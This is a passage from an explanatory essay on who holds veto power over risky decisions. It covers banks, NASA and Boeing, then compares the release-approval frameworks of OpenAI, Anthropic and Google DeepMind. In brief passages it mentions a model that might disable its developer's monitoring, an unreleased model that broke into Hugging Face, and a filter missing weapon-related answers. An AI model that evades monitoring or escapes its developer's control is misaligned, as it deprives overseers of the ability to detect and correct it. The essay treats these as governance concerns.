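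Aghion and Tirole's account fits the chief executive and the group CRO, who didn't know enough to intervene. It fits the committee less well, because its members had the main figures. The danger is easier to see in hindsight, though, and the finding that nobody had alerted the board comes from an investigation that a board committee commissioned. Tougher terms might not have prevented a loss. Archegos told Credit Suisse in October 2020 that all its other banks adjusted the margin on its swaps as the risk changed, yet one of them, Nomura, still lost about $2.9 billion.

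After the Archegos default, Credit Suisse removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. It also set strict time limits for ending breaches. Before the default, it had moved only four clients to margins that adjusted automatically, which would have helped with Archegos. It moved 195 in the 90 days after it, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities than technology.

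### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven crew members. During launch, a piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the agency did not work this way. Managers sometimes disregarded a "time out" called for safety. During the flight, they also turned down engineers who wanted pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove the damage without them. The burden of proof had also fallen on the people who were worried before the Challenger disaster.

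After Challenger, NASA had already created a safety office at headquarters in 1986, but the office's head lacked direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. In 2002 a task force proposed a form of co-signature in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one of "three keys" to a launch.

The shuttle programme could also waive its own technical requirements. It had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, as telling reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". By contrast, managers in the US Navy's submarine safety programme could not relax a requirement without the consent of two other bodies,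 one responsible for the requirements and the other for checking compliance.

The investigators therefore recommended an independent technical authority. Under the proposal, published by Spaceflight Now, NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly. The authority alone would grant waivers from technical standards, and it would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies. This last power is less obvious but might have mattered more for Columbia, because over 22 years managers had come to treat foam strikes as routine maintenance, which would not prompt anyone to use a veto.

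The evidence for this design came from organisations with good records. The Navy had run nuclear reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Launches that the Aerospace Corporation independently checked for the US Air Force had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These organisations also differed from NASA in training, budgets and the machines they used, so we can't tell from the figures how much of their success came from independent authority.

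NASA set up the technical authority. SpaceRef reported that a task group reviewing NASA's preparations to fly again was satisfied that the agency had met the intent of the recommendation. NASA also opened an Engineering and Safety Center to run its own tests and analysis. The center gave people who might object a source of information outside the programme, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms turns formal authority into real authority.

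A disagreement in 2006 showed the limits of the objectors' power. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next flight of the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had objected and who had accepted the risk. By contrast, the foam problem had not come up at the launch review before Columbia's last flight.

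### Boeing engineers working for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets some engineers employed by manufacturers decide on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed these engineers, while the FAA supervised the system. The engineers could refuse to certify a part, but they worked for the company that wanted the certificate and often helped develop the same aircraft. NASA intended its technical authority to be free of these ties.

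There is a good argument for having Boeing's engineers do certification work on the FAA's behalf. They know the company's designs better than a visiting inspector could, and the FAA has never had enough specialists to check everything. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, an independent inspector who depended on Boeing's explanations might approve whatever the company proposed.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. After an investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some engineers who represented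 the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the regulator.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how many engineers changed a decision because of pressure, but a formal right to refuse is of little use to an engineer who is afraid to report it.

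Under changes Congress made in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual engineers, the engineers can speak directly to FAA advisers, and managers who interfere with their work face fines. In February 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had left fewer opportunities for interference. Boeing still paid the engineers, however, and the panel found that managers could retaliate against them through pay and through the rankings that decided whom to furlough.

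### What a strong veto costs

A final veto would have kept Discovery on the ground in 2006. Refusals like this are the most direct drawback of a strong veto, and they are hard to count because nobody sees how the cancelled project would have turned out.

Berg estimated that 15% of the refused mortgages would have defaulted within two years if the bank had granted them. That figure is consistent with the risk managers refusing a fifth of the loans, in line with their 80% approval rate. Berg's own formula, however, assumes that the loans they prevented made up a third of the total, which gives 10%. Both are rough estimates, but under either one, at least 85 of every 100 refused borrowers would have avoided default for those two years.

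The refusals probably still made sense for the bank. It earned a margin of about 1% a year and expected to lose roughly 31% of a loan of this kind when the borrower defaulted. The refused loans would therefore have cost it between 1.6% and 2.3% a year. The bank's caution hurt the reliable borrowers it refused, although some could presumably borrow elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable estimate for spacecraft or aircraft, where refusals are few and each project is different.

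People with a veto may also refuse in order to protect themselves. At Berg's bank, colleagues blamed risk managers, not loan officers, for excessive defaults. A risk manager could expect blame for a bad loan and no praise for a good one, so the safest course was to refuse anything doubtful. The bank countered this with an unwritten understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. They approved most applications, but the study doesn't show how many refusals were defensive. Such an understanding could also push a risk manager to approve bad loans in a month when most applications are poor. At Credit Suisse, the risk staff were too lenient, perhaps because an angry client was a more immediate problem than blame for a default that might never happen.

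The third danger is that revenue staff stop looking for risks themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate gets their favourite project, worth b to them, only if the superior hasn't studied the choices. The reward for extra work by the subordinate is therefore proportional to (1 − E)b, where E is the share of decisions the superior studies. If that share rises from 20% to 80%, the subordinate keeps only 20% of the reward for investigating instead of 80%, and has much less reason to investigate.

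Berg cites experiments by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in which people put in less effort when they felt controlled, and a study by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to risk controls by exaggerating their subjective judgements of borrowers. These drawbacks are real, but they didn't cancel the benefit at the bank Berg studied, where defaults more than halved even after any loss of effort by the loan officers. Credit Suisse's traders did leave credit risk to another team, but that team didn't provide a strong check and kept looking for terms that Archegos would accept.

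## Who can stop a release at the leading AI developers

At the leading AI developers, the chief executive or other senior managers hold the power to stop a release. Risk staff may advise, and at Anthropic one senior officer must also approve, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safety framework gives anyone in a risk function a final veto.

Suppose a tester finds, six days before a launch, that a new model gives useful help with one step in making a biological weapon in 3 of 50 attempts. A filter should have blocked all three answers but missed one. The tester wants two more weeks to fix the filter. The product team replies that the step is minor and that the company can improve the filter after the launch. Companies differ in who hears the tester's objection and who can make the product team wait.

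### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The second version, dated April 15, 2025, appears to still be in force. OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra, a model it was preparing for release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

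OpenAI's framework covers three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches "High" if it could help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", it must have them during development too, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

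The tester's model would first go through automated tests. OpenAI runs these on a version that almost never refuses, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could extract. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. The framework doesn't assign this job to a particular team, so OpenAI could reorganise its safety teams in July 2026 without amending the framework.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper testing, for example by outside biologists. It also reads a second report, on the safeguards. In the tester's case, the group could recommend the launch or ask for more evidence about the filter. If it found the filter too weak, it might propose launching only to vetted customers rather than delaying the release, because OpenAI wants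 the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. That person makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster".

There is a reasonable case for this rule. If a launch had to wait for the group's advice, the group could block it indefinitely by asking for one more test, and nobody would have to defend the refusal. A chief executive who overrules the group at least takes responsibility. But the rule sets no conditions, so the chief executive doesn't have to show that the matter is urgent, give reasons in writing or tell the board.

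The rule also affects what gets recorded. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group, and the group's decision and reasoning. If the chief executive rejects a recommendation to wait, there is a written record, as there was when NASA's administrator overruled two officials about Discovery in 2006. But if the chief executive decides before the group has met, there may be no recommendation to record.

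OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say on the group's decisions. OpenAI keeps the terms short to bring in fresh opinions, but this also lets leadership drop a persistent objector when the term ends, without dismissing anyone.

The next step up is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, the committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. These powers are strong on paper, but the framework doesn't require the committee to see a decision before the launch, or require anyone to tell it that the Safety Advisory Group disagreed. Unlike the board of a large American bank, OpenAI's directors might have to ask for this information. In the tester's case, they would have six days to do so.

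### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on December 2.

Anthropic's main review covers the whole company's risks rather than those of a single launch. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and some of its internal ones. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks that model adds.

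Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any development or release that depends on it may go ahead.

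They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. This is a useful difference from OpenAI. If the tester's criticism of the filter is among the comments on a Risk Report, directors will receive it even if no manager wants to escalate it, but only after the decision. Most launches will probably fall between two Risk Reports, and the policy has no equivalent step for sending comments on those models to the board.

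The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" decisions to develop or release a model. The chief executive and the officer decide together, so it seems the officer could hold up the tester's launch by refusing to sign. The policy has no procedure for disagreements between them, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who may remove them. The officer's veto is weaker if the chief executive can remove them than if only the board can. For banks, the Basel Committee wants the board to approve the removal of the CRO.

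Besides approving releases, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks that it has enough resources and receives complaints about breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. A co-founder who leads research understands the models and can't easily be ignored, but is also checking work from their own side of the company.

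Anthropic might conclude that AI models in general have made biological attacks considerably more likely, but that its own new model adds little risk because rivals already sell something similar. It calls this marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the usual two signatures. This is the only point in the policy where the Trust can directly block a decision on risk.

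The protection depends on someone deciding that the argument played a "major" role. The policy leaves judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two people who would otherwise decide alone. An officer who wanted to avoid the extra approvals could describe the comparison with rivals as a minor point, but the directors would see the report soon afterwards and could object.

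OpenAI has a looser rule for a similar case. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The framework doesn't require special board approval.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, mainly because of what rivals might do during a pause. The company can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.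 A chief executive can stop a launch without a safety framework, so the rules matter when someone lower in the company wants to stop one.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on September 22, 2025. The framework is built around safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptably low. When a model reaches a capability threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before release. Examples of such bodies in the February 2025 version included Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

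A council that must approve a safety case has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group. How much it would help the tester depends on who sits on it and whether a more senior executive can overrule it, but the framework did not specify either.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 15, 2025 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3, September 22, 2025 |
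| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person they choose | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body inside the company |
| Power of the board | Can review and reverse decisions | Receives decisions; must approve, with the Trust, when comparison with rivals plays a major role | No specific power over a release |
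| Route for dissent | Any employee can raise a concern about a breach or about how OpenAI applies the framework | Anonymous or named reports of breaches, with more than one choice of recipient | No specific route |
| Internal deployment | Significant new agents, large-scale use of models with High hacking ability, and all models at Critical | Models whose risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Large-scale use of models that reach the thresholds for AI research |

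Four other large developers wrote shorter rules in 2025, all of which left the decision with management. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision, and employees could report concerns anonymously. Meta left approval to a leadership team that could first require more tests or safeguards. Amazon's senior leaders had to approve the safeguards for any model that crossed a critical threshold. xAI planned to assign an owner to each risk and noted that employees could raise concerns about imminent threats with the government. A California law has since made frameworks compulsory for large developers, so some details may have changed.

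### Objecting after the decision

If OpenAI's chief executive reads the tester's results and decides to launch on time, the tester can ask for a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, unless the information is too sensitive. The tester can also raise a concern about a possible breach of the framework or about how the company is applying it. OpenAI promises to investigate possible breaches and to correct those it confirms.

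Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to a choice of at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic has to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. Every quarter the board receives a summary of all reports, including those that turned out to be wrong, and Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. An updated reporting policy published in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

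Access to evidence makes these rights more useful, because an employee who has seen only a summary can't easily tell that a conclusion is wrong. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few deletions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance had to receive the complete report. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

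These channels are designed mainly for reports of broken rules, so they suit the tester's complaint poorly. No rule has been broken if the right people read the evidence and decided that the risk was acceptable. At Anthropic, the tester would have a good case if someone had removed the failed filter test from the papers, but would merely be disagreeing with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer if they had seen the test and thought it unimportant. OpenAI's wording is slightly broader, since a concern about how the company applies the framework could include a concern about its judgement.

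Neither framework delays a launch while the company investigates a complaint, so a three-week investigation will finish about two weeks after the tester's model has gone on sale. If testers had the right to stop a launch until overruled, it would stay on hold until the chief executive ordered it to resume. But one mistaken employee could then delay a product for hundreds of millions of people, which may be why no developer is known to have given testers this right.

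Outside experts have recently begun to work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun something similar. These experts may give a worried tester someone else to talk to, but neither company's framework gives them a vote on a release.

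### Models that stay inside the company

Someone has to decide whether to release a model by its launch date, but a developer's own engineers may start using it without anyone making a similar decision. The frameworks also cover this internal use less fully.

OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only its staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A model that reaches the High threshold for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to switch off the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. A model with High ability in biology needs security controls during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. OpenAI could therefore leave the tester's filter broken during months of internal use without breaching the framework. That is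 defensible if OpenAI trusts its employees more than it trusts the public, but it offers little protection against an employee who wants to do harm.

After an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules. Software must now check the internal activity of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The aim is to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing required at about 20%. This gives research teams a strong reason to ask for exceptions, so it matters who may grant them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

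Anthropic must cover an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already covered, either by sabotaging important work or by speeding up AI research. Models that carry out large-scale research without human direction always qualify. If Anthropic finds between reports that a model qualifies, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, it must explain how it decided to start using the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

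That check comes mostly after the fact. A model could do a month of research, and help build its successor, before any outsider learned of it. Anthropic also reviews models before its staff start using them, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how. But the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't commit the company to this process, so Anthropic could presumably change it without asking the board.

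### Who owns the company

A chief executive who can ignore a risk function still answers to the board, and whoever elects the board can influence how long it will tolerate a delayed release.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, then held about 26% of the shares but kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI accepted that the Safety and Security Committee would belong to the Foundation. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

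This power is much clearer than the one in the framework OpenAI had written six months earlier. If the committee heard about the tester's filter, it could stop the launch without first showing that anyone had broken a rule. But when the new structure began, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat only on the Foundation's board.

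In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee's authority may still be more formal than real, because its members have other jobs and see only a small part of what happens at OpenAI. They need someone to bring them evidence the chief executive has not filtered.

When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and that the trustees may not directly hold its stock. Fortune reported that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it.

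Public shareholders will therefore have almost no means of forcing the launch of a delayed model. The founders can be patient. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less money at stake in a launch, and they can do so without losing the controlling vote that lets them decide on one.

The same arrangement protects the founders if they are too eager to release a model. One of them, Amodei, is one of the two people who approve a release. Apart from using its power over marginal risk analysis, the Trust can oppose the founders mainly by electing directors who will oppose them. A board can normally replace a chief executive, but electing a new director takes far longer than six days, and few directors would remove a chief executive over one filter.

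Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it, so their opinion could arrive 37 days after the directors first see the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would make any doubts the reviewers raise more likely to change a decision.

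The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change to Anthropic's policy, but the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the framework, and the chief executive or their delegate decides. If a rule would block a release, OpenAI's leadership can therefore change the rule instead of breaking it, although the board could reverse the change.

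Google DeepMind has no comparable body behind its framework. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta. A founder could easily stop the launch over the tester's problem, but would be very hard to overrule if he did not care about it.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores each developer on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the people who make the decisions. The researchers also published their reasons for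 the scores.

The totals were low, ranging from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance had the largest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that combined its peers' best rules would have scored 75%. Most of the missing rules therefore already existed at other developers, and a company could adopt them without a scientific advance.

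One criterion was whether each of the twelve companies had a senior executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Developers also tended to use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause. OpenAI's rule about filibusters is unusually clear by comparison, though it gives the advisory group very little power. Vague wording can also protect a company legally, because a commitment to consider a step is hard to violate, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

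The scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer might listen to its testers more or less carefully than its score suggests. The researchers also looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was, which helps explain how Anthropic could score 75% for a risk officer whose independence the policy does little to protect. They took their criteria from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, which some of them had helped write, so a company that manages risk well in some other way might score badly.

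Anthropic's total is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version would probably gain marks for its regular Risk Reports and the Trust's power to demand outside reviews, but lose some for dropping the promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues also worried that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could all lower their standards together. Anthropic now openly allows that comparison, though with the extra approvals. Its score for a risk officer is more likely to still be accurate, because the post remains and has much the same duties.

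The study's scores for OpenAI should still describe the company's current framework, which was published in April 2025, eight months before the study appeared. The scores don't cover OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that has its own section on who is responsible for managing risk. That document explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, and OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. When OpenAI finishes rewriting the older framework, the first thing to check will be whether the chief executive can still decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

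## Competition, deadlines and the time allowed for testing

A chief executive who makes the final decision on a release may still feel unable to delay it, because a rival could launch first. How much a delay hurts the company depends partly on how careful its rivals are.

Bouvard and Lee (2019) modelled this problem for financial trading in *Competition Theory of Risk Management Failures*. In their model, many firms look for the same opportunity, such as an underpriced bond. Before they start looking, each firm decides whether to run a risk check on any trade its staff find. The check shows whether the trade suits that firm, since the same bond may offset one bank's existing risk and add to a risk that another already has too much of. But checking takes time, and the opportunity disappears once enough firms have traded on it.

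### When a check is worth the wait

Suppose half of the trades a firm is offered suit it and are worth 4 each, while the other half don't and lose 2 each. A firm that accepts every trade without checking gains 1 on average. A firm that checks first makes only the good trades, so it gains an average of 2 per opportunity. Checking is therefore worthwhile unless the delay more than halves the firm's chance of getting the trade.

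In general, checking pays if

p(checked) × ρ(π + α) > p(unchecked) × π

Here π is the average value of a trade, α is the extra gain from a good one, ρ is the share of trades that are good, and each p is the chance of being in time.

If a boom raises the average value to 2.5, a good trade is worth 5.5 and a bad one loses only 0.5. Checking is then worth 2.75 and skipping the check is worth 2.5, so skipping is better if checking lowers the chance of getting the trade by more than about 9%.

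Booms are more dangerous when the bad outcome is rare and very large. Suppose 99 trades in 100 earn 1 more than the average and the hundredth earns 99 less. When the average trade is worth 1, a check that lets the firm avoid the bad trade almost doubles the value of an opportunity, to 1.98. When the average rises to 10, the check raises the value only to 10.89, and an 8% fall in the chance of getting the trade cancels the benefit, even though the bad trade still loses 89. Bouvard and Lee expect the worst failures in firms that have good reason to check but are chasing very attractive trades.

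### How haste spreads

Firms that skip the check also make the opportunity end sooner, because they trade earlier and make the bad trades as well as the good ones.

In the first example, suppose there is room for 30 trades per 100 firms, a firm takes ten days on average to find the opportunity, and a check takes two more days. These figures are invented. The table shows what one firm can expect, depending on what the others do.

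| | All other firms check | No other firm checks |
|---|---|---|
| How long the opportunity lasts | 11.2 days | 3.6 days |
| Chance of being in time with a check | 60% | 14.5% |
| Chance of being in time without one | 67% | 30% |
| Expected gain, average trade worth 1 | 1.20 with a check, 0.67 without | 0.29 with a check, 0.30 without |
| Expected gain, average trade worth 2.5 | 1.65 with a check, 1.68 without | 0.40 with a check, 0.75 without |

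In the ordinary market, firms will keep checking if everyone else does. But if nobody checks, a firm that starts checking earns slightly less than before. Each firm would earn four times as much if they all checked, but none can bring that about alone.

In the boom, a firm can expect to earn more by skipping the check, even if all the others check. All the firms therefore skip it, and each expects to earn 0.75. The boom leaves them worse off, because each could expect 1.20 in the ordinary market if they all checked.

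Bouvard and Lee also study a version in which firms have slightly different information about how good the market is. Firms then check trades only when market quality is below a single threshold. The threshold is lower when competition is stronger, or when checks are slow compared with the time it takes to find a trade. Under heavy time pressure, firms also respond less to how risky the trades are. If the opportunity always closes before a check could finish, it makes no difference how much the check would have revealed.

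In Bouvard and Lee's model, bonuses are not badly designed, firms bear their own losses, and shareholders would approve of skipping the risk check. Better pay rules or a stronger reporting line would therefore not solve the problem. Bouvard and Lee favour compulsory standards for risk management, which would slow every firm at once.

The evidence for Bouvard and Lee's model is circumstantial. In a 2013 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, more than half of chief risk officers named market conditions as an important factor and noted that banks tend to take more risk as markets pick up. The 15 largest American underwriters of mortgage securities doubled their output between 2004 and 2006, and two of the most aggressive, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, failed in 2008. That fits both the model and the explanations based on pay. In an earlier draft, Bouvard and Lee wrote that they knew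 of no rigorous empirical findings bearing directly on their theory.

### From trades to AI models

AI developers also compete for many of the same customers, and one company's launch pressures the others to respond. Automated testing may not relieve that pressure. If a developer halves its testing time but rivals release models twice as often, testing puts it at about the same competitive disadvantage as before.

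Developers can still win customers after a rival has launched. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears within six to 12 months. A developer that launches two weeks late therefore loses only a small part of the time its model would have led. But PitchBook also argues that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer than a benchmark lead, because customers build products such as Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems. Signing a large customer before rivals do may matter more than beating them to a better model.

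A bad launch can also lose a developer customers, whereas a bad trade in the model doesn't affect the firm's chances of getting the next one. A developer whose AI model fails a test can often repair it and launch later. Both differences make checking more worthwhile for a developer than for a trader. However, the traders bear all the losses from their mistakes, while a developer may not pay for harm to people outside the company.

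Each trading firm is too small to affect how long an opportunity lasts, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so if one waits, the others may feel less hurried. A handful of companies can also agree on a minimum testing period more easily than hundreds can.

Speed may also benefit the public, since a programmer or patient who could use a better model loses something from each week of delay. Bouvard and Lee find that when opportunities can vanish even if nobody trades on them, it is not always best for every firm to check.

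### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best-documented case of compressed testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new rules on catastrophic risk. According to a July 2024 article in *The Washington Post*, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week. One person familiar with the matter said, "We basically failed at the process."

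A member of the Preparedness team gave a more favourable account. The team had anticipated the problem and agreed with senior executives in April that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team member said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that afterwards the team said, "Let's not do it again." An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

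The fallback plan was a sensible way to protect the tests from the deadline. Because OpenAI had a tested version ready, a bad result would not have forced it to choose between safety and its launch date. But the plan could help only if the problem showed up within the week and someone had time to understand it, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, so they were objecting to the process rather than to a danger they had found.

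In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless".

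According to a *Financial Times* article reposted by Goldbach (2025), OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how careful it was, because software can now run in an afternoon what might once have taken weeks. But some tests are hard to speed up. To find out how much a determined criminal could get from a model, testers may fine-tune it, or train it further on specialised data. People familiar with such tests said they required outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o,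 which could then solve one biological task, but none for newer models. OpenAI said there was no agreed method for fine-tuning tests.

Critics also objected that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Staff can save time by testing a checkpoint first, then repeat the most important tests on the final version so that they don't have to assume the two are alike.

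### When the studies take longer than the next model

An extra week or two of testing would not be enough to assess some dangers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

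Tests of AI's ability to do AI research have a similar problem. Anthropic publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its new models. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it noted that it was becoming harder to rule out that the models had reached its threshold for this ability. In February 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that reaching such a conclusion took more subjective judgement than it would like.

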